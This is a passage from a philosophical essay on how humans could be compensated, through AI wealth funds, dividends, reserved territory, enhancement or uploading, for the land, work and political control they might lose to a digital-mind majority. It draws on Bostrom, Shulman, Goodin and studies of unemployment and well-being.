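To prevent this dilution, society could reserve a share for humans or limit the number of digital minds. Bostrom and Shulman say that maintaining a universal basic income would require regulating reproduction in the short run, not only in the very long run. To pay every mind $14,000 a year out of the same 10%, the government could allow only about 99 digital minds per human instead of a million. The economy might then never grow 1,000-fold, since the minds it prevented would presumably have done much of the work.

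Anyone with suitable hardware could break the limit, so the government would also have to check what runs on privately owned computers. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a digital inspector could search a machine, report whether it found a crime, and then delete its own memory of everything else. Even with such inspections, states would have to cooperate, because a country that allowed unlimited copying could soon have most of the world's workers.

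A reserved share is much easier to administer and need not be large. In this example, 0.36% of output would pay every human $50,000 a year. A reserved share requires a rule about who counts as human, including whether an upload still does, and a justification that the digital majority can accept. Paying a single dividend to each group of copies would avoid a special rule for humans. Bostrom and Shulman have suggested that closely related AI systems might hold some rights collectively. With one dividend per group, nobody would gain by copying themselves, but a developer could get around the rule by making each new mind slightly different.

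Reserving a share seems the better choice financially, but it doesn't address voting. Bostrom and Shulman point out that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either regulate their creation or modify one person, one vote. If it does neither, the human share lasts only until a majority votes to abolish it. So humans may need some limits on digital reproduction or digital voting, even if their money doesn't depend on those limits.

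### From the Windfall Clause to open investment

Most existing proposals are about sharing AI profits among humans, and few consider digital claimants. An early example is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. AI companies would promise in advance to donate part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could have produced them. The promise would have a low expected cost because such profits were unlikely. The donations were meant to benefit humanity broadly, including by compensating people who lost their jobs to AI and reducing inequality. The clause was also meant to show that AI companies were serious about the common good.

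In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) instead proposes letting individuals, funds and governments all over the world buy shares in the one or more companies that would develop AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human abilities). In one version, a single American company develops AGI, and each foreign country's stake is capped at a high level, such as 20%. The American government would regulate the company but promise not to nationalise it or impose confiscatory taxes. To make this promise more believable, the company could spread its data centres over several countries and give foreign governments a joint power to switch them off.

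Bostrom gives three reasons for this model. Property law is well established, so it may be more reliable than a new institution. If powerful people everywhere own shares, they have a personal interest in protecting everyone's property rights. And the plan is close enough to existing arrangements that companies and governments might accept it. The model gives investors a return and gives potential enemies a reason to cooperate, but none of Bostrom's three reasons is that people are owed compensation.

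Bostrom's model also does little for people who have nothing to invest. He estimates that the Gini coefficient of world stock ownership, a measure of inequality on which 1 means one person owns everything, is about 0.90 to 0.92. If the United States nationalised AGI and all Americans had an equal stake, the figure would be about 0.96. By this measure, his model is more equal than nationalisation, but still very unequal. He adds that taxes would spread some of the gains, and that charities and governments could buy shares for the poor.

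Bostrom also suggests that people may not need shares at all. If one slightly generous investor ends up with 1,000 galaxies and gives away 0.1% of them, every human could have about 10 solar systems. This is one hundred-thousandth of the quadrillionth share in the second minimum level, but it would still satisfy most personal wants many times over. It is a much weaker guarantee, because nobody has a right to the investor's generosity. Bostrom doubts that this prospect would reassure many people before it came true, and he notes that some people want more than their rivals have.

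Critics of the model doubt that any government could credibly promise not to seize the most valuable company in history. Bostrom has answered that this affects how likely the model is to be adopted, not how desirable it is, and that investors still trust the United States enough to buy its bonds. A more fundamental criticism is that founders and early investors would keep enormous gains from a technology that endangers everyone. He has replied that there should be a presumption against punishing people retroactively for acting under the existing rules, and that governments could still tax the largest fortunes more heavily. That may be a good reason not to confiscate the gains, but the model still falls short as a way to compensate people, because it pays those who financed the risk and not the bystanders exposed to it.

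Bostrom intends the model mainly for the period before full superintelligence. In a digital-majority world, the landowner's shares would be no safer than her farm unless enough digital minds also had an interest in protecting property.

### Dividends, compute and "universal high income"

The largest recent proposal comes from US senator Bernie Sanders. His bill would make leading AI companies hand over 50% of their stock in a one-time tax, according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI*. The stock would go into a public fund worth about $7 trillion, which would pay out 5% a year, or about $1,030 for each of some 340 million Americans. A public commission could also use the fund's votes to block decisions it considered harmful. Futurism's *Bernie Sanders Announces Plan to Seize Half of AI Industry* reports that Sanders's model is the Alaskan fund that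 pays residents a yearly dividend from oil revenue.

Sanders argues partly for a fair share, saying that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should share in the proceeds. He also complains, according to Financial Express' *50% tax on AI companies?* (2026), that companies used much of this material without permission or payment, which sounds much more like a claim for compensation. The payments don't match that claim very well, because an American who never published a word would get the same $1,030 as a novelist whose books helped train the models, and a Kenyan novelist would get nothing.

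Anthropic, an AI company, has a smaller plan that may come closer to compensation. It has committed 5% of its shares to a "public benefit fund", which Mint's *Safety net cue* describes as a way to solve problems caused by AI. Reuters values this stake at $75–100 billion, according to Buzzarena's *Elon Musk et Anthropic commencent à reverser l'argent de l'IA aux humains*. The board could add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in its value above a threshold. Divided among all humans, the initial stake would give each person a single payment of about $9 to $12. The fund may instead support charities or pay people directly affected by AI. Payments to people who had lost their jobs to AI would compensate for a loss, but Anthropic hasn't committed to making them. Blaze Media's *Big Tech plans 'universal basic income' fund* (2026) quotes the company as saying only that it could explore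 "direct distributions to specific populations", and notes that the details may change.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also supports public payments if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, quotes him as saying that a significant fraction of workers would then probably need long-term income support. Taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for it. Amodei justifies the support by the loss of work, but income support normally depends on what people need now. A surgeon and a cleaner who both lost their jobs might therefore get the same payment, although the surgeon had lost far more income.

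Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, now prefers ownership to income. Knight reports that he no longer thinks fixed cash payments are enough by themselves and favours public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", which would give people access to computing power. In an interview quoted in *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* (Rajan, 2026), he says he wants people to feel they are participating in something that grows more valuable. People would receive this share of the gains whether or not they had lost anything. The value of a share in computing power would depend heavily on how it was defined. A right to a fixed number of chips would lose most of its value as hardware got cheaper, whereas a right to a fixed fraction of all computing power would keep pace with the industry. Humans could rent out that fraction to digital minds, which need computing power to live.

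Elon Musk has justified his "universal high income" in different ways. Rajan quotes him as calling federal checks the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI, which would make them a response to a loss. But Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'* that when Musk predicted an age of abundance and universal high income after a White House meeting in September 2026, he also said that jobs would evolve rather than disappear. If he is right about jobs, there is much less unemployment to compensate. Musk has also promised every child in America one share in his company SpaceX, which would be a gift rather than compensation. Buzzarena puts this at $146 for each of 72 million children.

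In *A Piece of the Machine*, Liam Byrne (2026), a British member of parliament, proposes a national fund that would help build AI infrastructure and share the wealth it creates. He links the proposal to growing public opposition to data centres, which he compares to the resistance to steam-powered mills. Companies may also offer to share wealth because they need public support. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI may be seeking protection against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. Such a bargain can still benefit the public, but the payments may last only as long as the companies need public support.

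Schemes that pay every citizen would also have the dilution problem if digital minds became citizens. Under Sanders's plan, a company that created 340 million eligible minds would cut every American's dividend to about $515, and it could do the same the following year.

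## The case that abundance does not replace what was lost

Even if one of these schemes works and the landowner gets her $5 million a year for life, she could still complain that she hasn't got back what she lost. Goodin's essay on compensation, first published in 1989, contains an argument that would support her.

Goodin wanted to explain why governments may not do certain things to people even if they pay them afterwards. His explanation is that the government can sometimes pay only with the wrong kind of thing. He rejects two explanations other writers had given, that some losses are infinitely bad and that nobody can compare them with money. If a loss were infinitely bad, no gain could justify even the smallest amount of it, and hardly anyone values anything that highly. If comparison were impossible, people facing a hard choice might as well toss a coin. But Jean-Paul Sartre described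 a student who had to choose between joining the French Resistance and staying with his aged mother, and the student was surely right to agonise about it.

### Two kinds of compensation

Means-replacing compensation gives people other means to the same ends they had before the loss. Goodin's examples are an artificial leg for someone who has lost a leg, and a sighted assistant for someone who has gone blind. Ends-displacing compensation leaves people as well off as before by helping them pursue different ends. His example is a free Mediterranean cruise for someone in mourning. The cruise might conceivably make the mourner as happy as before, but sunshine and good food have nothing to do with the person who died.

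If the government gave the landowner another farm as good as her own, that would be means-replacing compensation, while a yacht and a life of parties would be ends-displacing. The $5 million could be either, depending on what is for sale. Goodin thinks money works well for ordinary property because the victim can buy another object just like the one she lost. But if digital minds have covered all the good farmland with solar panels, no amount of money will buy her a farm, so the $5 million can only pay for a different life.

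Governments mostly aim for means-replacing compensation. They build ramps for people in wheelchairs and provide talking books for blind people. Goodin cites Oxford researchers who studied eighteen forms of British support for ill and injured people in the late 1970s. Only four or five of the eighteen paid anything for pain or lost abilities, and the amounts were usually small. Monogamous societies also don't let a blind man take a second wife to make up for his blindness, although that might make him happier overall.

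### Why equal well-being is not enough for Goodin

Many economists would find this preference odd. If the landowner is indifferent between the farm and the yacht, swapping one for the other does her no harm, and the government may as well choose whichever is cheaper. An "indifference curve" connects all the combinations of goods that a person considers equally good. On these economists' view, compensation only has to return the landowner to the same curve.

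Goodin replies that the curve does not distinguish between two kinds of indifference. A traveller may be indifferent between two roads to Glasgow because both get him there at the same time and with the same effort. He may also be indifferent between going to Glasgow and going to Edinburgh because he would enjoy either city just as much. If somebody diverts him onto the other Glasgow road, he still gets where he was going, but somebody who forces him onto the Edinburgh road has chosen his destination for him.

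Goodin compares this with taking from one person to give to another. Paying the landowner in full answers the complaint that she has lost out so that others could gain. But the government has also redistributed *within* her life, by taking what she needed for farming and giving her what she needs for sailing. He thinks this is wrong for the same reasons as taking from one person for another's gain, so ends-displacing compensation answers only half the objection to taking her farm.

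Goodin gives two reasons why people should be left to pursue their own ends. One is the unity of a life. He says there is no point in being a saint and a sinner on alternate days. If the landowner has spent thirty years improving her soil, moving her to a new life with equal pleasures would mean that effort led to nothing. Goodin would let people who prefer a less coherent life live as they please, but in the landowner's case somebody else is forcing the change.

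The other reason is respect for the aims people have actually chosen. Suppose a man sells his neighbour's house without asking, then explains that he got an excellent price, which the neighbour would certainly have accepted. He may be right, but the neighbour never agreed to the sale.

This argument seems to rule out too much, because the landowner wouldn't have agreed to a forced swap for an identical farm either. Goodin admits that replacing her means might also interfere with the course she has chosen, but thinks this is much less serious than forcing new goals on her. That's plausible, but it means the two kinds of compensation differ only in degree.

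Goodin concludes that preventing the loss of something irreplaceable is better than compensating people for it. He mentions a stolen Constable painting worth £100,000 that a church had insured for only £2,000. The vicar explained that the church could never replace the painting, so there was no point in insuring it for its full value.

### Food, farms and homelands

Consumption is the easiest loss to compensate for. People want food, heating and medicine mostly for what these do for them, and an enormously rich economy could supply plenty of all three. The exceptions are things nobody can make more of, such as houses by the sea. Even if every human received millions, they would still have to bid against each other for the same houses.

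In *Compensating for climate change loss and damage*, Page and Heyward (2016) apply Goodin's distinction to people harmed by climate change, asking whether a thing is a means to someone's end or part of the end itself. Some Inuit groups hunt caribou for food, and if the caribou disappear, shops can sell them other food. But the hunt is also part of Inuit culture, and groceries don't replace that. To find out how someone values a thing, Page and Heyward suggest listening to how that person talks about it. Someone who values a piece of land as a means will describe what it is good for, while someone who thinks it is sacred will tell stories about how it became so.

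The answer matters because almost any compensation can look means-replacing if officials describe the victim's ends broadly enough. The landowner wants to farm this valley, but officials could also say she wants to farm, to work outdoors, or to have a satisfying life. Another farm would let her farm, and the yacht might give her a satisfying life. A digital parliament would have strong reason to choose the broadest description, but if the point is to respect her aims, it has to use her own description of them.

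Sometimes no substitute will do. Madock (2021), in *The Irreplaceability of Place*, considers the people of Tuvalu and Kiribati, island states that may disappear under the rising sea. He calls something irreplaceable if no substitute could be valuable in the same way, and argues that a homeland usually is, for three reasons:

- It connects people with their past, since their ancestors lived on that very ground.
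- It has a personal value that doesn't transfer, so one nation's homeland would be merely a place to live for another.
- It is sacred in the sense defined by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, which means that it is valuable because it already exists. Nobody would think the world better for having as many homelands as possible.

Even a perfect copy, which Madock calls a "cloneland", would not replace what was lost, just as a widower would not accept an identical replica of his wife.

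He therefore thinks that both of Goodin's kinds of compensation fail. Offering new territory treats the homeland as a means to shelter and self-government. Money and other pleasures don't address the loss at all, and may add to the harm, because offering someone money for the right to destroy her homeland suggests that it is worth no more than its price.

Madock is right about the insult, but he is too critical of new territory. Islanders need somewhere to live and govern themselves, and he agrees they should get it. New land replaces some of what they lost, and it becomes insulting only if the people who provide it claim to have replaced everything. He recommends combining relocation with a public apology or a truth and reconciliation commission. This might help the landowner too, but only if parliament believes it wronged her. A digital majority can't sincerely apologise for taking the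 land if it thinks it made better use of it.

Unlike in Tuvalu, nothing in a digital-majority world forces the land to disappear. The law could reserve territory for humans. If the reserve included the landowner's farm, she would lose nothing and need no compensation. A reserve somewhere else could still give her wheat fields and human neighbours. An accurate virtual copy of her farm would have some value, since she could show her grandchildren the view from the porch, but it would be a cloneland.

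Abundance also makes it harder to justify taking her land. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a civilisation that could collect the rest could leave the whole planet to humans and give up very little. The pressure on her farm would be greatest early on, when there were many digital minds but they still had to get most of their energy and materials from Earth.

### Whether income makes up for lost work

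Many people have lost jobs and received money, so there is more evidence about work. *Happiness and unemployment* (1995) used a survey that followed the same Germans over several years to measure how much unemployment reduced their satisfaction with life and how much of that drop was due to lost income. It found that well over three quarters of the drop had nothing to do with income, so replacing a worker's whole wage would have made up for less than a quarter of it.

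Knabe and Rätzel (2011), in *Quantifying the psychological costs of unemployment*, think such estimates are too high because they don't distinguish between temporary and permanent changes in income. When Knabe and Rätzel made the distinction, the estimated harm from causes other than lost income fell by half. It was still about twice the harm from lost income, so replacing the wage would make up for about a third of the total harm.

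A much larger income might still outweigh the loss. Suppose that losing a job halves someone's income, and that every doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction. On Knabe and Rätzel's figures, being out of work then lowers satisfaction as much as halving that income twice more. An unemployed person would need four times her old income to be as satisfied as before, or at least eight times on the 1995 figures. The landowner gets a hundred times her old income. The calculation is rough and assumes that the pattern continues at incomes far above those of most people in the surveys. But if it's roughly right, $5 million a year could leave her more satisfied than she was when she had her work.

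Unemployment may also be a poor guide to a world where hardly any human has a job. In the German survey, people who had left the labour force were much less unhappy than people who were unemployed. Some of the harm may come from wanting a job when one's neighbours have one, which would be weaker if few people had jobs. Some evidence also goes against the usual view. According to PsyPost's *Why unemployment is sometimes associated with an increase in happiness*, the economist Jianbo Luo found that the main benefit of employment is related to income.

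An article from SPSP, a society of social psychologists, adds that most unemployed people seem able to enjoy their days but suffer when they think about their lives as a whole. Goodin's distinction would explain this well, because someone with plenty of pleasant days but no project has lost an end, and a survey of her moods might not detect that loss.

The best experimental evidence comes from a refugee camp. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Hussam, Kelley and colleagues randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh to a job, a weekly payment of equal value, or a control group. The job, which involved survey work, raised well-being substantially more than the cash did, and 66% of those who had it were willing to keep working for a while without pay. A 2021 version of the paper reported that cash alone did not improve psychological well-being, although each weekly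 payment was more than twice what recipients had in savings.

These refugees could not legally hold formal jobs in Bangladesh, and Hussam and colleagues describe many of them as unoccupied. Rich humans in a digital-majority world would have far more to do. The trial is good evidence that people can value work apart from the pay, but it doesn't show that they need a job rather than just something worthwhile to do.

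A much bigger trial in Texas and Illinois gave people money without taking away their work. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,000 adults on low incomes who received $1,000 a month for three years with a control group of 2,000 who received $50 a month. OpenAI provided $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments because Altman thought that AI might make a basic income necessary, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. The larger payments raised household income by about 40%. People who received them reported higher well-being than the control group in the first year, but not in the second or third.

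This is weaker evidence against abundance than it seems. Based on the survey figures for income and satisfaction, a 40% rise in income should add only about 0.1 of a point on a seven-point scale, which would be easy to miss. The participants also hadn't lost anything that the payments were meant to replace. Pathways to Work, a US government review of employment research, lists 58% of them as employed. Corinth and Mayhew (2026) count 35 randomised trials of guaranteed incomes, of which 30 report effects on employment. Such trials can show whether money leads people to work less, but that doesn't tell us whether it makes up for work they can no longer get.

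How people use free time also matters, because the usual answer to the loss of work is that humans could choose their own projects. In the trial by Vivalt and colleagues, participants who got $1,000 a month worked one or two hours less a week and mostly used the time for leisure. They spent no noticeable extra time on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. An extra hour or two a week is hardly enough to start a new life, but the result gives no reason to expect that people will take up projects simply because they have more money.

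Chosen projects could fully replace some of the purposes of work. If the landowner liked being outdoors and getting better at something difficult, she could grow wheat for pleasure. But if she wanted to feed people who needed her wheat, a hobby farm would not help, because digital minds would feed them more cheaply whether she farmed or not. Abundance would have removed the need she wanted to meet. The government could hide this by paying people to do pointless jobs and telling them the jobs were useful, but those people would then falsely believe they had got back what they lost.

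### Political control

Humans want political control partly for protection, which other things could provide. If the treaty bots that Bostrom and Shulman suggest worked perfectly, humans might be safer than they are now under elected governments. But people also want to make decisions about schools, cities and wars, and a guarantee of safety would not give them that power.

Self-government in a territory reserved for humans could replace part of the control they would lose. Madock discusses a proposal by Dietrich and Wündisch that polluting countries give some of their land to drowned island states, which could then govern themselves again. That would restore most of the power a small island nation had. Humanity now decides what happens to the whole planet, so even a very large reserve would leave it with much less control than it has now.

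Paying each person separately also can't replace the power humans lose, because they held it only as a group. In a country of 300 million people, the landowner's own vote hardly ever decides anything, so she personally loses very little when digital minds outvote her. The serious loss is that humans can no longer decide things together.

### What the digital majority could say in reply

People change their goals all the time, and are often glad afterwards. Farmers retire, and emigrants come to love their new countries. Some of these changes follow events they didn't choose, such as illness or the death of a spouse. This is good evidence that a forced change need not ruin someone's life, but it doesn't show that anyone may force one, just as a widower's happy remarriage doesn't excuse the drunk driver who killed his first wife.

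Some losses might also happen without anyone being wronged. Suppose parliament leaves the farm alone, but digital minds grow wheat in factories at a tenth of the price and the landowner goes bankrupt. She loses the same land and work. Goodin doesn't expect compensation for losses caused by the ordinary operation of markets. If nobody has wronged her, compensation has no wrong to correct, and there is much less reason to object if the help she is offered leads to a different life. A large part of human losses may happen this way, since digital minds can replace human workers without breaking any law.

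Page and Heyward partly answer this by suggesting that countries could compensate victims of climate change out of solidarity, without first proving who caused a particular storm. They also think that people who saw a loss coming can still have a claim, because they may fairly say that others should have prevented it. For a digital majority to exist, somebody has to build the minds and give them votes, and the people who make those decisions can foresee who will lose by them.

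Goodin says that people who have lost something irreplaceable should still get whatever compensation is possible, even if it is ends-displacing, because that is better than nothing. But he denies that the compensation makes the taking legitimate. For example, it is right to pay a dead soldier's widow £100,000, but that doesn't justify using the figure to decide whether flak jackets are worth buying.

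But this argument carries a practical danger, because a digital majority that believes payment can't justify its actions may see less reason to pay. The landowner would be better off if parliament paid her and wrongly considered the matter settled than if it accepted Goodin's argument and kept the money.

### Whether "outweighed" means "compensated"

Finally, the digital majority could argue that a large enough benefit outweighs her loss, whether or not it replaces what she lost. Goodin discusses a real case in which the Roskill Commission, while studying sites for a third London airport, asked residents what price would be just high enough to compensate them for moving. Eight per cent said they would not move at any price. Goodin accepts that few of them would deny being better off *in some sense* with £5 million for a £5,000 house. But they meant that no amount of money could replace lost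 friends.

Whether an outweighed loss is also compensated depends partly on whose gains outweigh it. The digital minds' gains can't compensate the landowner, because she doesn't receive them. But if officials weigh her loss against her own gains, and she really is no worse off than at the baseline, she has received full ends-displacing compensation and can't fairly say that the government paid her too little.

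A farmer who loses her family's farm and is offered $5 million a year by the government can still say that the money doesn't replace the farm. If the government raised its offer to $50 million, the benefit would outweigh her loss by more, but she would be no closer to growing wheat on her family's land. If it instead offered her an equally good farm across the river that earned the same $50,000, she would gain nothing overall but would get back almost everything she had. So a benefit can outweigh a loss without replacing it.

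Goodin grants that a policy can be justified even if some of its victims lose something nobody can replace. The airport may be worth building, and the farm may be worth taking if millions of digital minds badly need the power. But he goes too far when he says it is "simply irrelevant" whether the new goods the state forces on people are as good as the old ones. That would mean a government that takes her farm and leaves her rich and happy has wronged her as much as one that leaves her destitute. More plausibly, generosity reduces the wrong without removing it. The $5 million counts in the government's favour, but if there was an equally good farm across the river, the government should have offered her that first.

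## The case that enhancement and uploading are the best payment

If there is no farm across the river, the government may do better to offer the landowner something other than money. She has one body and one lifetime, which limit how much she can benefit from $5 million a year. If human well-being has a ceiling, she was already close to it on her farm. People who favour enhancement or uploading argue that these can raise the ceiling. A longer life, better health, wider understanding and deeper enjoyment would let her benefit more from everything else, including money.

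Bostrom and Shulman write that a society with advanced AI could give humans perfect health, very long lives, "superhappiness", better minds, material riches, virtual experiences that nobody can have today and, for those who upload, minds that run orders of magnitude faster. The government has so far offered her only material riches.

Some of these benefits also partly avoid Goodin's objection to compensation that pushes people towards new ends. Health, time and a good memory are useful for almost any goal, whereas a yacht is useful for sailing. A farmer could spend an extra century farming, if she could find the land. It is less clear that radical enhancement avoids the objection, since the philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks it can change what a person values.

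### Why abilities might keep paying off when money doesn't

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) defines a posthuman as a being with at least one central capacity far beyond what any human can reach today without new technology. He considers three capacities: healthspan (staying fully healthy, active and productive), cognition (which includes understanding music and jokes as well as mathematics) and emotion (enjoying life and responding well to events and other people). He argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be good for most people now alive. He grants that other posthuman lives would be wretched, as some human lives are.

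Bostrom argues for a longer healthspan mostly by appealing to what people already want. In one survey he cites, only 27% of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, but 64% later said that reaching 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no smoking, alcohol or stress. Those restrictions should have made a longer life less popular. Bostrom suspects that people treat the first question as a chance to show that they have come to terms with death, and the second as a practical choice. Elsewhere he suggests that Beethoven and Goethe might have kept growing as artists if they were still alive, though he admits that they might have turned into rigid old grumps.

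Cognitive ability contrasts most sharply with money. An extra $100 does far less for a millionaire than for a poor person, but Bostrom sees no similar decline for ability. Gifted musicians seem at least as eager to improve as people with no musical talent. Fame and money may explain some of that eagerness, so he imagines people in solitary confinement for life, with books, instruments and paints, and guesses that the most talented would still work at least as hard to improve. If ability keeps its value up to the top of the human range, it would be strange if further gains were worthless.

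The evidence for this is thin. Bostrom says it rests on anecdotes and personal observation, and he concedes in a footnote that some people may have become talented because they wanted talent more to begin with. Wanting more of something also doesn't prove that one would benefit from it, as plenty of billionaires still want more money. But the argument can work even if ability becomes somewhat less valuable as people gain more of it. For someone on $5 million a year, the next doubling of income costs another $5 million a year, so a gain in ability needs to bring only a small benefit to be better than the same amount spent on extra income.

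Emotion is the hardest capacity to assess, because the best posthuman feelings may be ones that nobody has had. Bostrom compares us to children, who can't see why adults make such a fuss about romantic love. He also points out that the three capacities make each other more valuable. A long life is worth more to someone who keeps finding things to learn, and both are worth more to someone who can enjoy them. Someone whose life was ten times as long, with each year twice as good, would get twenty times as much out of it.

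### Whether she would be the one who benefits

Being posthuman might be good even if becoming posthuman would not be good for a particular person. Bostrom imagines an ordinary man, Joe Bloggs, who agrees that the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life than his own. If some process replaced Bloggs's memories, goals and personality with Haydn's, Bloggs might no longer exist, in which case the process would not have benefited him.

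Bostrom replies that enhancement needn't wipe anyone out in this way. He thinks the case that a person survives it is strongest under these conditions:

- She gains abilities without losing the ones she had, and can still use the old ones.
- The change is gradual, and she freely and competently chooses each step.
- She keeps her memories, many of her basic desires and many of her relationships.
- The change fits her life story and her idea of herself.

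He doesn't require all of them, because growing up doesn't meet them all either. An adult remembers nothing of being a baby and wants very different things. He argues that any standard of identity strict enough to rule out a human becoming posthuman would also rule out a baby becoming an adult, yet nobody thinks it is bad for a baby to grow up. If people normally matured into posthumans, we would see failing to do so as a misfortune.

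This is a good reply to anyone who thinks no human could benefit. But an adult may have a marriage, a career or land she has spent thirty years improving, and a baby has none of these to lose. Bostrom accepts that existing commitments can matter. If Bloggs is devoted to his wife and she badly wants him to stay human, becoming posthuman may be bad for him overall. Still, Bostrom thinks most people could keep their commitments after enhancement, and could often keep them better. The landowner has already lost her largest project, so she has less to lose from enhancement than most farmers do. It would be awkward for the government to use this as an argument, though, because it took the project from her.

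Bostrom also concludes only that becoming posthuman *could* be good for most people. He sets aside the costs, the risks and the effects on society, and assumes that a posthuman would have other posthumans for company. The landowner would have to consider all of these when judging an actual offer. She might also find it hard to choose each step freely if the government had taken her farm and would pay her in no other way. If she uploaded, the emulation might not be her, though the calculations that follow assume that it would be.

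### What a longer or faster life does to a fixed share

Suppose the landowner has 40 years left and a life on $5,000 a year is neutral, as in the earlier example where her farm income was ten times the neutral level. If her well-being each year is the natural logarithm of her spending in multiples of $5,000, a year on $5 million is worth ln 1,000, or about 6.9, and 40 such years are worth about 276.

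Now suppose the government makes her life ten times longer but gives her no extra money. Her $200 million has to last 400 years, which leaves $500,000 a year (interest would make the longer life look even better). Each year is now worth only ln 100, or about 4.6, but the 400 years together are worth 1,842, nearly seven times as much as before.

Uploading could give the landowner more years in which to spend the money, since she could run faster than a human brain. Sotala (2012) notes in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that a mind running just 10% faster than another gains more than an extra month every year. At 100 times human speed, she would live 4,000 subjective years in 40 calendar years. If a subjective year costs an upload as much as a year costs a human, she could spend $50,000 on each, which is what her farm used to bring in.

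| What she gets | Subjective years | Spending per subjective year | Lifetime total, if u = ln c | Lifetime total, if u = 1 − 1/c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 40 | $5 million | 276 | 40 |
| $2 billion | 40 | $50 million | 368 | 40 |
| $200 million and a tenfold longer life | 400 | $500,000 | 1,842 | 396 |
| $200 million and a speed of 100 | 4,000 | $50,000 | 9,210 | 3,600 |

Ten times the money adds a third to her lifetime total on the logarithmic curve and almost nothing on the curve with a ceiling. No amount of money alone could match the tenfold longer life on the curve with a ceiling, and on the logarithmic curve she would need about $5 × 10^23 a year, some four billion times the world's current annual output.

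These totals count the four-thousandth year as much as the first, which is debatable. On the logarithmic curve, her total would be highest if she ran 368 times as fast as a human and lived on about $13,600 per subjective year. Few people would choose that many years of modest comfort over fewer good ones, but she would not have to maximise the total.

She may also be unable to buy that much speed. Under Amdahl's law, which Sotala cites, n processors run a program 1/((1 − f) + f/n) times as fast as one processor, where f is the fraction of the program that can run in parallel. If 1% of the work has to happen in sequence, adding processors can't make the program more than 100 times as fast. Extra hardware might then give her something more like a larger working memory.

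The rest of the world would not speed up with her. If she ran 100 times as fast as her neighbour, she would wait an hour and forty minutes for his one-minute answer to a question, and 75 years for a nine-month wheat crop to ripen. She could slow down to talk to him or to farm, but then she would lose the extra years.

### Humans as super-beneficiaries

In this calculation, the uploaded landowner gets 33 times as much well-being from the same money on the logarithmic curve. That would bring her closer to being a super-beneficiary herself, and it suggests another argument for uploading. Much of the moral pressure on humans to give up resources comes from the claim that digital minds can use them better. If humans became digital and could use resources just as well, this reason for preferring other minds would disappear. Uploaded humans also wouldn't need farmland to feed themselves.

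Hong's square-root formula gives humans about 0.01% of the total in his example, but would give them half if they became as efficient as the super-beneficiaries.

Uploads might not catch up, though. An upload has to reproduce the workings of a brain in detail, while the designers of other digital minds can use any method that works. Sotala reports estimates of 10^18 to 10^25 operations a second for an upload, and of 10^14 or fewer for a mind designed from scratch. The estimates are old, and nobody has built either kind of mind to test them. But even with the smallest gap in these estimates, the landowner would need 10,000 times as much computing as a designed mind, and she would be back at 0.01% under Hong's formula. She could try to become more efficient by editing her own mind, but Sotala expects this to be harder for uploads than for minds built to be easy to modify.

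Even if uploading succeeds, uploads who can keep buying extra years have little reason to be content with a small share of resources. Uploading could therefore end the argument that humans waste resources but still leave more minds competing for the same computers.

### How Bostrom values a longer life

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, has put numbers on some of these benefits, though for another purpose. He asks how much risk of extinction people alive today should accept in order to get superintelligence, which he expects could cure ageing. Without it, he assumes, they have 40 years left on average. With it, they would face the same yearly risk of death as a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, however old they became, and so have a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises their life expectancy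 when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. Bostrom calls the 1,400 years conservative, partly because it leaves out uploading with backup copies.

He then adjusts for how good the years are. In his main model, a year after superintelligence counts twice as much as a year now, and in a variant, ten times as much. He also allows for diminishing returns, since few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He makes utility proportional to quality-adjusted years raised to the power 0.74, a figure based on studies of how people value length of life. His main model also discounts the future by 3% a year.

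The table adds these assumptions one at a time to the choice between launching now and never launching.

| Assumption added | Value of the new life (remaining life now = 1) | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years instead of 40 | 35 | 97% |
| Each year is twice as good | 70 | 99% |
| Diminishing returns | 23 | 96% |
| 3% annual discount | 2.6 | 61% |

Diminishing returns cut the value of the prize by two-thirds but hardly change the acceptable risk. In Bostrom's fuller models, where people can also delay the launch to make it safer, diminishing returns lengthen the best delay but leave the overall results similar. Discounting matters much more for anyone who wants to use long life as compensation. To a landowner who discounts her future at 3%, 1,400 years of doubly good life are worth only 2.6 times what she has now. That is still large compensation, but it no longer far outweighs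 everything else she might care about.

Better health alone can't easily justify the doubling of quality. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. For those patients, a year of excellent health was worth at most about 1.09 years in their present health. They valued staying alive much more than getting well. This supports offering people longer lives, but it suggests that most of the doubling would have to come from something other than health, such as wealth or enhanced minds.

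Bostrom argues that extra years of life look unappealing because old age now brings illness, loneliness and a shrinking future. He is answering people who think that a life is complete at about seventy and that more years would add little. A seventy-year-old with youthful health and her friends still around her would have plenty of reason to go on. This seems right at seventy, though nobody has lived long enough to know whether it holds at seven hundred.

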